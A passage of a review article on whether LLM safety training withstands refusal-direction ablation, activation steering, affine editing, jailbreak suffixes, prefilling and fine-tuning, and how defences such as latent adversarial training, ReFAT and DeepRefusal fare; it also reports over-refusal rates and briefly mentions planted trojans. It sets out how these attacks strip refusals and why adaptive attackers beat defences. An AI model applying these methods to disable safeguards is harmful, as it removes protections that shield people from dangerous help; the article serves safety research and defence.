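# Robustness of safety training to activation steering and other attacks besides refusal ablation

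## Refusal inside a language model and the attacks on it

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Safety training is the part of this further training that deals with requests the model should refuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers pair harmful requests with safe refusals and train the model to respond with those refusals.

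Refusals trained this way are reliable in ordinary use, but people who try to remove them often succeed. In 2024 researchers showed that deleting one direction from a model's internal activations switches off most refusals, and several groups have since built or tested defences against that attack. A model that resists it may still be vulnerable to a different edit of the same activations or to a cleverly worded prompt. Whether it is depends on where refusal is represented in the network and how each attack affects it.

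### Safety training and the refusal direction

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three forms of safety training on the same base models. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. A reasoning-augmented variant puts a written chain of reasoning before each example decision. Preference optimisation takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely than the other. All three shape what the model writes without specifying how the network should arrive at a refusal internally, and the resulting mechanism can be surprisingly simple.

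A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given moment the activations. In the small model that Labunets studied, with one billion parameters, the list has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. One can treat the list as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions and ask whether some direction in that space corresponds to anything recognisable.

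In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations over each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction that points from the typical activations for harmless requests to those for harmful ones. Activations vary across layers and tokens, so this method gives many candidate directions per model. The researchers picked the one that did best on a separate set of instructions, where removing it had to suppress refusal, adding it had to cause refusal, and the model's behaviour otherwise had to change as little as possible.

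They did this for 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing; for Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. With the direction added, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction mostly left scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics within measurement error of the originals, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, dropped for all 13 models. The edited Llama-3 8B would still repeat a stock refusal sentence when asked to, so the edit doesn't merely block certain phrases.

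Arditi and colleagues regard their work as an existence proof. They acknowledge that their extraction method relies on several heuristics, and they warn that the work may not carry over to untested models, including larger and proprietary ones. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger. In the four models they checked, it already responds to harmful text before any safety training. Labunets notes that later studies trace refusal to several directions, but removing one is enough for the attack to work on these 13 models.

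### Three edits to the same direction

Write h for the activations at some point in the network and r for the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The product r·h is then a single number, the coordinate of h along r, and it measures how far the activations lie in the refusal direction. Ablation subtracts exactly that part:

h' = h − r(r·h)

The edit sets the coordinate along r to zero and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and every token, so the model never represents the direction. They also show that one can build the same edit into the weights by removing the r component from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. This permanent version is mathematically equivalent to the first and is also called abliteration. Programs for automated ablation search, such as Heretic, try many ablation edits and keep the most effective.

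Activation steering adds a vector while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the chosen vector and α its strength. When v is the refusal direction, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α towards complying. Ablation sets the coordinate to a fixed value regardless of its starting value, while steering shifts it by a fixed amount, so the result depends on the starting value. On an undefended model, the two methods often have similar effects despite this difference.

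Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that ablation's use of zero to represent "no refusal" is arbitrary. Activations often lie far from zero, and the average coordinate for harmless requests can be well above or below it. Affine editing therefore removes the coordinate along the refusal direction, as ablation does, and then adds an offset that moves the activations to the harmless average. The user can then add a multiple of the gap between the harmless and harmful averages, and adding the full gap once moves the activations to the harmful average. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on finding refusal directions, compares the three edits and treats affine editing as a generalisation of the other two. It also notes that ablation acts across many layers, while affine editing acts at one.

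The offset can matter a good deal. When Marshall and colleagues tried ablation on Hermes Eagle, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, the model produced stray digits and word fragments. With the affine edit, the same model answered fluently. In Llama-3 8B, they found that without the affine edit, the same steering strength produced quite different refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. With it, whether the model refused depended largely on the steering strength for both kinds of request.

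### Why resisting one edit does not imply resisting another

Suppose refusal depended only on the coordinate along r. Harmful requests have a coordinate of 3, harmless ones have a coordinate of −2, and an undefended model refuses anything above 1. Ablation moves a harmful request to 0, and steering by −5 moves it to −2. The model answers in both cases, so a tester would have no reason to distinguish between the two attacks.

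Suppose a developer now trains the model against ablation, so that it refuses anything above −1. Ablation still moves the harmful request to 0, but the model now refuses at 0, so the defence works. Steering by −5 still moves the request to −2, and the model answers it. An affine edit to the harmless average also moves the request to −2, with the same result. No threshold could stop these two attacks without making the model refuse harmless requests too, because both attacks put the harmful request exactly where the harmless ones are.

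A model can also withstand a shift but not ablation. Suppose a model refuses when the coordinate is above 1, as the undefended model did, but training has raised the coordinate of harmful requests to 30. A shift of −5 leaves a harmful request at 25, and the model still refuses. Ablation sets the coordinate to 0, so the model answers.

| Model | No attack | Ablation | Steering by −5 | Affine edit to the harmless average |
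|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses above 1, harmful requests at 3 | 3, refused | 0, answered | −2, answered | −2, answered |
| Refuses above −1, harmful requests at 3 | 3, refused | 0, refused | −2, answered | −2, answered |
| Refuses above 1, harmful requests at 30 | 30, refused | 0, answered | 25, refused | −2, answered |

The shift of −5 comes from the original model, where the gap between the two averages was 5. An attacker who measured the model with the coordinate at 30 would find a gap of 32, shift by that much, and get an answer. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker designs or re-tunes it with knowledge of the defence. An attacker can compute the vector from the model under attack (its own vector) or take it from another model (a borrowed vector). Tests that use only borrowed vectors or old settings are weak evidence that a defence is robust.

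Both attacks also have side effects on harmless requests. In the model that refuses above −1, ablation moves both harmful and harmless requests to 0, so the ablated copy refuses everything. A defender may be content with that, since the attacker ends up with a useless model, but only a test that includes harmless requests would reveal it. Steering moves a harmless request from −2 to −7, which is further out than any value that normally occurs in the model.

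Arditi and colleagues observed the counterpart of that last effect in a real model, Llama-3 8B. Subtracting the difference vector reduced refusals to 1%, the same level as ablation. But it raised the model's loss on its own answers to ordinary requests from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 under ablation. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

The example is much simpler than a real network. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, later layers can react to an edit made in earlier ones, and no sharp threshold separates refusing from answering. The example shows only that resistance to one edit does not imply resistance to another. Only experiments can determine how often trained models resist one edit but not the other.

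### What an attacker needs access to

An input-based jailbreak changes only the prompt or the conversation, so anyone who can type a message can attempt one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including translating the request into a language with little training data, wrapping it in fiction, and having another model rephrase it repeatedly. Some adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparent nonsense at the end of a request, are found through an optimisation that uses the model's own gradients, so the attacker needs the weights to find the suffix but not to use it.

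A jailbreak suffix can suppress the same direction that ablation removes. Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and measured the refusal direction with and without it. With the suffix, harmful requests looked much like harmless ones along that direction, while random suffixes of the same length left the activation along it high. This gives some reason to hope that a defence against ablation might also help against jailbreak prompts, but the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

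In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer as if the model had already agreed, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs the model can do this, but a user of a hosted service can do it only if the provider allows it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem credit Qi and colleagues with the term "shallow alignment" for safety training whose protection reaches only a few tokens into the answer. Prefilling exploits this weakness, because if the model decides whether to refuse in its opening words, an attacker who supplies those words bypasses the decision.

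Ablation, steering and affine editing all require access to the activations, which in practice means running the model on one's own hardware. Permanent ablation changes the weights, as does harmful fine-tuning, which trains a released model further until it stops refusing. Anyone has this access to an openly released model. According to Labunets, insiders, thieves and other sufficiently capable adversaries can also have it to closed models.

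Fine-tuning is at least as effective as the activation edits. When Arditi and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests with matching answers, refusals fell to zero. Meta's Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labeled 8% of the resulting answers safe, compared with 15% after ablation and 16% after steering. Fine-tuning takes more preparation because it requires a set of harmful answers to train on, while ablation requires only the requests. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the training data are benign.

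A person who holds the weights can also prefill, prompt and sample as often as they like, and can remove any protection that lies outside the weights. One such protection is the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation. The permanently ablated Llama-2 7B answered 22.6% of harmful test requests with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Qwen models hardly reacted to the change. The lower figures are useful to a service provider but of little use for judging an open model, because the attacker can leave the prompt out.

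### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. Papers differ in how many attempts the attacker gets and in who decides whether a response counts as an answer.

Most scoring schemes count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60% without any single attempt becoming more effective. To test the effect of repetition by itself, they also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, 100 times each. Half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once by the strictest standard in that experiment, and all of them did by the loosest.

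The loosest standard was keyword matching, which looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every response without one as a success. It takes little compute and is still common, but it can count harmless responses as successes and harmful ones as failures. The appendix of Arditi and colleagues gives examples of both errors. An edited model asked for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat replied, without any refusal phrase, that no such proof exists. Gemma 7B, asked how to make a bomb, gave a harmless recipe of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. A keyword matcher would score both as successful attacks. In a third case the model opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful outline anyway, which the same matcher would score as safe. Arditi and colleagues therefore report two scores, one from keyword matching and one from Llama Guard 2.

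An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a translation attack tested on three models succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when scored by keyword matching, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a language model scored it against a written rubric. In a sample of 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, 31 neither refused nor helped with the request, but merely translated it back into English.

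Incoherent output causes the same problem, and it matters more for attacks on activations than for most prompts because a clumsy edit can leave the model unable to produce coherent text. The digits and fragments that ablation drew from Hermes Eagle contain no apology, so a keyword matcher would count them as a complete success. The rubric behind the 2.7% figure comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a benchmark designed with such cases in mind. The rubric gives refusals zero and scores other responses by how specific and convincing they are. Under its guidance, human graders should penalise long incomprehensible strings heavily, ignore disclaimers that leave the content intact, and give no credit for general, harmless remarks about the topic.

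Most recent work uses another language model, known as a judge, for this grading. Judges are a clear improvement because they read for meaning, but they also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the choice of evaluator can change a study's conclusion, and that evaluators which split the question into parts, as StrongREJECT does, perform best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several judges with 6,642 human labels and reports accuracy only slightly better than chance. One attack tries many random variations of a prompt and keeps whichever the judge scores highest. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

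The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because the human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so "coin flip" describes performance on difficult cases, not on a normal test. The paper also lists 1,437 responses as harmful and calls them 78% of the total, although by its own counts they would make up 22%. Still, judges' errors plausibly overstate how well attacks work. The paper adds that defences which make a model produce meaningless text instead of a harmful answer may confuse judges further, though it did not test any. A gap of a few points between papers that use different judges probably means nothing, but a fall from 80% to 5% under one judge and one attempt budget is harder to dismiss, provided that the remaining answers are still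 readable.

A low attack success rate can also come from a model that refuses too much, so it should be read alongside the rate of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless questions worded to look dangerous. In Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's tests of Gemma-2-9B, preference optimisation cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts drawn from StrongREJECT from 72.1% in the base model to 0.0%, but raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 31.6%. With the reasoning-augmented version, 7.9% of those prompts succeeded and over-refusal was only 0.8%. On a second set of jailbreak prompts, however, the success rate was 38.6% for the reasoning-augmented version and 3.4% for preference optimisation.

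## Latent adversarial training, tested with one ablation attack

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a small change that makes the model do badly on a training example, and the developer updates the weights so that the model does well despite the change. In latent adversarial training, the algorithm changes the model's internal activations, also called latents, rather than the prompt. Ablation also changes activations, so a model trained this way might resist it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025). Of the three models they compared, the latent-trained one was either the most or the least resistant to ablation, depending on which model supplied the refusal direction.

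### How the training works

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations at a chosen layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into the output. Training then solves

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

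Here y is the desired output, θ stands for the weights of both parts, and L is a loss that grows as the output departs from y. The sum runs over the training examples, each with its own perturbation δ. The inner maximisation is the adversary. It takes repeated gradient steps to find the δ, no longer than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss with δ still in place. Without the limit ε, the adversary could overwrite the activations entirely, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch, so that the model is less likely to train against activations that would never occur.

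Embedding-space adversarial training has the same objective but applies δ to the embeddings, the vectors that a language model converts tokens into before its first layer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that text doesn't allow small changes, so an adversary that works on the prompt itself has to swap or append whole tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. By their count, an earlier method that trains against such token sequences requires 299 times as much computation as theirs. A perturbed embedding need not correspond to any real token, but training against perturbed embeddings still made the models they tested considerably more robust to three methods of generating jailbreak prompts.

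Casper and colleagues perturbed activations deeper in the network because later layers represent concepts in a more compact and abstract form, and because the adversary can reach activations there that no prompt would produce. They hoped that this would expose failures for which nobody had yet found a prompt. But the method takes more effort to configure, because its results depend on the choice of layer and they found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

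Ablation at a single layer is a perturbation of this kind. It moves the activations by a distance equal to the size of their component along the refusal direction, so an adversary at that layer could choose it whenever ε is at least that large. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that ablation is close to the worst perturbation for refusal, which suggests that an adversary trying to break refusal would find something similar. But the standard ablation attack edits every layer and every token without the limit ε, so a model can learn to withstand every permitted perturbation at one layer and still fail under ablation.

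### What the method had been tested against

Casper and colleagues explicitly say that their method isn't meant to protect against someone who can edit activations. They perturb activations only to prepare models for inputs that developers don't foresee. Many of their tests involved trojans, which are hidden responses planted in a model through poisoned training data. They planted eight in Llama-2-7B-chat while also training it on undesirable text, then trained it further on desirable text under latent, embedding or random perturbations. Latent perturbations did at least as well as embedding perturbations at making the model forget the undesirable text. At removing trojans, latent perturbations did better on one dataset and embedding perturbations on the other, and some settings of either entrenched a trojan further. Casper and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

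The adversary in those experiments was untargeted, meaning it pushed the model away from the desired output but not towards any particular bad one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version, whose adversary looks for the perturbation that makes a specific harmful answer likely. They perturbed four layers at once and combined this with refusal training and embedding-space training. On Llama-3 8B, the success rate of prefilling fell from 48.8% to 13.5% after refusal training alone and to 6.8% after the combined training. For optimised adversarial suffixes, the rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% and 0.9% respectively. With an untargeted adversary, the model did much worse on both attacks.

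They also tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking from a model and then to restore it by retraining on two examples. Retraining closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model when the removal had included latent adversarial training, compared with 74.7% without it. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues tested refusal ablation or activation steering.

### Three versions of Llama 2 under ablation

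Abbas and colleagues compared three variants of Llama-2-7B-chat. One was the released model with its standard safety training. The other two each had an adapter, a small set of additional weights. They trained one adapter while perturbing the embeddings and the other while perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32. They used the code of Casper and colleagues, whose adversary is untargeted, so their results provide little evidence about the targeted version that had done well against jailbreaks.

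For each variant, they estimated a refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activations at the last token in layer 14. They then removed the direction at every layer and token and tested the model on 520 harmful requests. Of these, 420 came from AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful instructions for the pairs, and GPT-4 wrote the other 100.

With each model's own vector removed, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of the requests, the standard model 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training did notably worse than standard training, but their confidence intervals give that claim little support. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 13.7% to 20.1% for the latent-trained model and from 16.9% to 23.9% for the standard one. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, or 18 of the 520 requests. Overlapping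 intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the interval for the gap itself includes zero. It runs from roughly −1 to 8 points, based on the reported standard errors and treating the two sets of answers as independent.

The embedding-trained model's advantage is much clearer, since its interval of 33.9% to 42.3% lies well above the other two. But these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of requests. The comparison includes only one trained model per method, and another training run might give a different rate.

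All 520 requests were harmful, so the test cannot show whether the embedding-trained model resisted the attack or had become more likely to refuse any request. A low refusal rate also does not always mean many harmful answers. When Abbas and colleagues repeated the attack with directions from other layers, ablation at layers 2 to 4 produced an unusually high share of invalid responses from the latent-trained model. Layer 14 remained the most effective for all three variants, which suggests that latent training had not moved refusal to another part of the network.

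### Own and borrowed vectors

Abbas and colleagues also attacked each model with vectors taken from other models. They applied the standard model's vector to the two adversarially trained models, and the latent-trained model's vector to the other two models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Vector taken from | Standard model | Embedding-trained model | Latent-trained model |
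|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 20.4% (own) | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| Embedding-trained model | no result | 38.1% (own) | no result |
| Latent-trained model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% (own) |

Each row compares the models under the same attack. The latent-trained model refuses most often in both complete rows, so it ranks first when all three models are tested with one shared vector. It ranks last when each model is tested with its own vector (the entries marked "own"), but that comparison changes the attack as well as the model, and the latent-trained model faces a stronger vector than the other two.

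A poor vector also explains most of the embedding-trained model's apparent resistance. Its refusal rate under attack falls from 38.1% with its own vector to 13.7% with the latent-trained model's vector. The standard model also loses more refusals to the latent-trained model's vector than to its own. A borrowed vector therefore did more damage than the model's own in two cases out of three, although borrowed vectors are usually the weaker test.

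An attacker who holds the weights can try several vectors and keep the best, so the fairest comparison uses each model's lowest refusal rate. That rate is 10.8% for the standard model, 13.7% for the embedding-trained model and 16.9% for the latent-trained model, which suggests that latent training helps a little. Sampling error would not easily explain its lead of about 6 points over standard training, but it could easily explain the lead of about 3 points over embedding training. The ranking is provisional because nobody tried the embedding-trained model's vector on the other two models.

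Abbas and colleagues describe a trade-off in which latent training makes a model safer against vectors from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The latent-trained model did refuse more often under the standard model's vector (25.8%) than under its own (16.9%). But the embedding-trained model refused almost as often under the same vector (24.0%), so the benefit may come from any further training that shifts the refusal direction. The claim of greater vulnerability rests on the gap of 18 requests. Ablation clearly removed most refusals from all three models. With the strongest vector tested, none of them refused more than about one harmful request in six.

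### Why the latent-trained model's vector works so well

Abbas and colleagues had expected perturbations during training to spread refusal over more directions, making it harder to remove. To check, they took the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in each pair and applied singular value decomposition to the set of differences. This technique finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the variation, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the next largest share, and so on.

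In the latent-trained model, the first component accounted for 54% of the variance and the second for 20%, about 74% in all. The shares were 49.4% and 4.8% in the standard model and 43.8% and 4.8% in the embedding-trained model. Latent training had concentrated the differences in the first two components, contrary to what the researchers expected. They suggest that a model trained under perturbations learns a more comprehensive representation of refusal, which a single vector can capture better.

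The 74% figure supports this less strongly than it seems to. The latent-trained model is less than five points ahead of the standard one in the first component, and most of the increase is in the second. Ablation removes only one direction, so if the refusal direction lies close to the first component, ablation would leave the second largely in place.

The first component's share is highest in the latent-trained model, which refuses least under its own vector, and lowest in the embedding-trained model, which refuses most. Labunets found a similar association in OLMo-2 1B, where refusal was easier to ablate with a single vector when its features were more concentrated. But three models are too few to confirm the pattern, and subject and wording also contribute to the variance in the differences. For example, one instruction asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities and another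 for tips on staying healthy. Concentration inside the latent-trained model also doesn't explain why its vector works so well on the other two.

### Attacks that remained untested

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one base model and one ablation technique, and did not comprehensively evaluate activation steering or other attacks. Their results therefore do not show how the three models compare under steering. That comparison would also depend on whether latent adversarial training had changed how far harmful requests lie along the refusal direction.

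The result under ablation may not hold against stronger versions of the same attack either. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later re-tested latent adversarial training on Qwen2.5-7B in *INSEP*. The training lowered the average harm score under plain ablation from 0.801 to 0.608. Under the automated search program Heretic, however, the score was 0.862, compared with 0.847 for the undefended model.

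## Training a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed

Latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation. Two other defences skip this search and instead ablate the refusal direction during training, teaching the model to refuse without it. Yu and colleagues call their version ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call theirs DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Both groups report that the trained models also resist jailbreak prompts they were not trained on. These results are the best evidence so far that hardening a model against ablation protects it against other attacks.

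### Why the protection might carry over

Suppose every successful jailbreak prompt works by lowering the activations' coordinate along the refusal direction. Ablation lowers the same coordinate directly. If ablation lowers it at least as far as any prompt could, a model that still refuses under ablation should also refuse under every jailbreak prompt, including those not yet written. Training against ablation would also take much less compute than training against jailbreak prompts, because computing one jailbreak suffix can take thousands of model evaluations.

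Yu and colleagues looked for evidence of this shared mechanism in Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They attacked each model with four kinds of jailbreak, using 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. GCG uses the model's gradients to optimise a suffix, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The fourth kind used templates written by people. The researchers kept the prompts that succeeded and measured the average shift each attack caused in the activations at the last token, compared with the original requests.

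In all three models, the shifts were aligned with the direction away from refusal much more than expected by chance, but only partly. For Llama-3 and Mistral, the plotted cosine similarities reach roughly 0.5 at most, where 1 would be perfect alignment. At 0.5, only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction, so the prompts also change a good deal else.

A second experiment tested whether the shift along this direction mattered. The researchers reran the successful jailbreak prompts, but reset the refusal coordinate to its average for the original harmful requests. All four attacks lost most of their success. This is stronger evidence than the alignment, but the reset might force a refusal however the jailbreak had worked, since Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. Yu and colleagues report,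 however, that Llama-3 8B scored 7.07 with the reset and 7.24 without it on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers to ordinary questions. A model that refused everything would have scored far lower.

The claim that ablation approximates the worst case has less support. Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, ranking them by how far each pushed the model from refusal towards compliance. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked close to the top. But ranking above random vectors is weak evidence in a space with thousands of dimensions. A gradient search, like the one used in latent adversarial training, would have been a stronger test.

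The argument also has a gap, because all this evidence comes from models that had not been trained with the defence. The training is supposed to make refusal depend on something other than the original direction, and a new jailbreak prompt might then suppress whatever replaced it.

### How ReFAT works

ReFAT fine-tunes a released chat model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, and 150 harmless requests that look dangerous. Every four training steps, it samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, averages the activations of each group, and takes the difference at each layer. In half of the training passes on harmful requests, it subtracts these differences from the activations in roughly the last three quarters of the layers and still trains the model to refuse. It doesn't edit the activations on harmless requests, so the model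 is also trained to answer normally.

In symbols, training minimises

L = −p·E[log f(y | x, H − R)] − (1 − p)·E[log f(y | x, H)] − E[log f(y′ | x′, H′)]

Here x is a harmful request and y its refusal, while x′ is a harmless request and y′ its helpful answer. H and H′ are the activations on the two requests, R is the set of current refusal directions at all edited layers, and f is the probability the model assigns to the answer. The probability p of an edited pass is 0.5. The program re-estimates R because training changes the activations, so a direction computed at the start might soon be out of date. After training, the model runs unedited.

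Yu and colleagues describe this as ablation, but the printed formula subtracts the whole difference vector, which in this reference's terms is activation steering at one fixed strength. Their test attack is instead an affine edit that sets each request's coordinate to the harmless average. They chose it because zeroing the coordinate had degraded the models in early experiments. At a single layer, both operations move the average harmful request to the harmless average. The model can then no longer use that coordinate to distinguish the two groups and has to rely on some other sign that a request is harmful.

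### ReFAT's results

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three judges. They compared ReFAT with plain refusal training, which uses the same data but never edits the activations, and with several forms of adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and training | Affine edit | Optimised suffixes (GCG) | Model-written (PAIR) | Genetic search (AutoDAN) | Human-written |
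|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, as released | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, refusal training | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B, ReFAT | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, as released | 85.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 70.0% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% |
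| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 21.1% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 7B, as released | 92.8% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 7B, refusal training | 44.2% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 18.8% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% |

Plain refusal training is the most informative comparison because it differs from ReFAT only in lacking the edit. On all three models, the edit cut the success of both suffixes and model-written jailbreaks by about half or more. It helped less against human-written templates, where plain refusal training alone produced most of the reduction on Mistral and all of it on Gemma. ReFAT caused little over-refusal. Llama-3 8B answered 97.2% of the harmless XSTest questions before training and 97.6% after, although on Mistral the share fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

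A model can resist adversarial prompts without resisting edits. The targeted version of the latent-trained Llama-3, by Sheshadri and colleagues, withstood suffixes somewhat better than the ReFAT model, but the affine edit succeeded on it almost as often as on the released model.

Yu and colleagues also examined suffixes that still broke the ReFAT-trained Llama-3. In the examples they print, the suffix made the model switch to Italian or very colloquial English, unlike the plain English instructions they had used to compute the refusal direction. They recommend computing the direction from more varied instructions. Their results may also depend on the model, since when Brugere and colleagues later re-tested ReFAT, Qwen2.5-7B scored lower overall with it than with no defence.

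### How DeepRefusal works

Xie and colleagues compute a single refusal direction from the original model, selecting it much as Arditi and colleagues did, and keep it fixed throughout. During training, the program decides at random whether to ablate at each layer, and then at random again for each token in the chosen layers. For token t at layer l, the edit is

h′ = h − Q_l·M_l,t·r(r·h)

where r is the refusal direction, as before, and Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At the recommended p of 0.5, a given token loses the refusal direction at a given layer a quarter of the time. The signal therefore disappears at unpredictable places, and the model has to rebuild the refusal from whatever remains.

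A second component of DeepRefusal targets prefilling. Some training examples begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to break off and refuse. The training data consist of 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples chosen to limit over-refusal. One training pass takes about 45 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Xie and colleagues tested four models and report that DeepRefusal cuts attack success by about 95%. They do not say which judge they used to measure these rates. Each cell in the table below gives the rate before and after training. CodeAttack presents a harmful request as a programming task, a format that did not appear in the training data.

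| Model | Ablation, own vector | Ablation, borrowed vector | Optimised suffixes | Code-formatted requests | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5% → 0.2% | 92.5% → 0.4% | 24.0% → 2.0% | 87.1% → 0.2% | 86.8% → 0.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4% → 36.9% | 90.4% → 0.0% | 34.0% → 6.0% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 30.1% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | no result | 94.8% → 0.0% | 82.0% → 8.0% | 86.5% → 73.5% | 95.8% → 0.2% |
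| Gemma 7B | 78.9% → 0.0% | 78.9% → 1.3% | 46.0% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 0.0% | 17.5% → 0.0% |

Most of these reductions are very large, with two clear exceptions. The first is Llama-2, where ablation with the model's own vector still worked on more than a third of requests, although ablation with a borrowed vector never succeeded. Testing only the borrowed vector would have made the defence look complete. Mistral's only ablation test used a borrowed vector, so its 0.0% is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who recomputes the direction. The second exception is code-formatted requests, which continued to work on Mistral for reasons the paper does not explain.

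Harmful requests translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam succeeded 20% to 29% of the time on the released Llama-3 8B and less than 1% of the time after training. These translations were not optimised against the model, unlike the suffixes in the prompts that broke ReFAT.

The defence also makes the model worse at handling harmless requests. The trained Llama-3 8B refused 29.0% of 200 borderline but harmless prompts, compared with 39.5% after plain refusal training. Xie and colleagues give no rate for the released model. The defence lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, though its general knowledge was almost unchanged. The results depend heavily on p, the probability of ablation during training. At p = 0.3, own-vector ablation still succeeded on 73.5% of requests. At p = 1, it never succeeded, but over-refusal reached 49.5%.

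### Ablation training without prefix training

DeepRefusal combines two kinds of training, so its success against prompts and prefilling might not come from the ablation. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with each component alone, which lets us separate their effects.

| Training of Llama-3 8B | Ablation, own vector | Optimised suffixes | Code-formatted requests | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
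| Refusal training only | 83.5% | 62.0% | 58.8% | 82.7% |
| With harmful prefixes | 77.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% |
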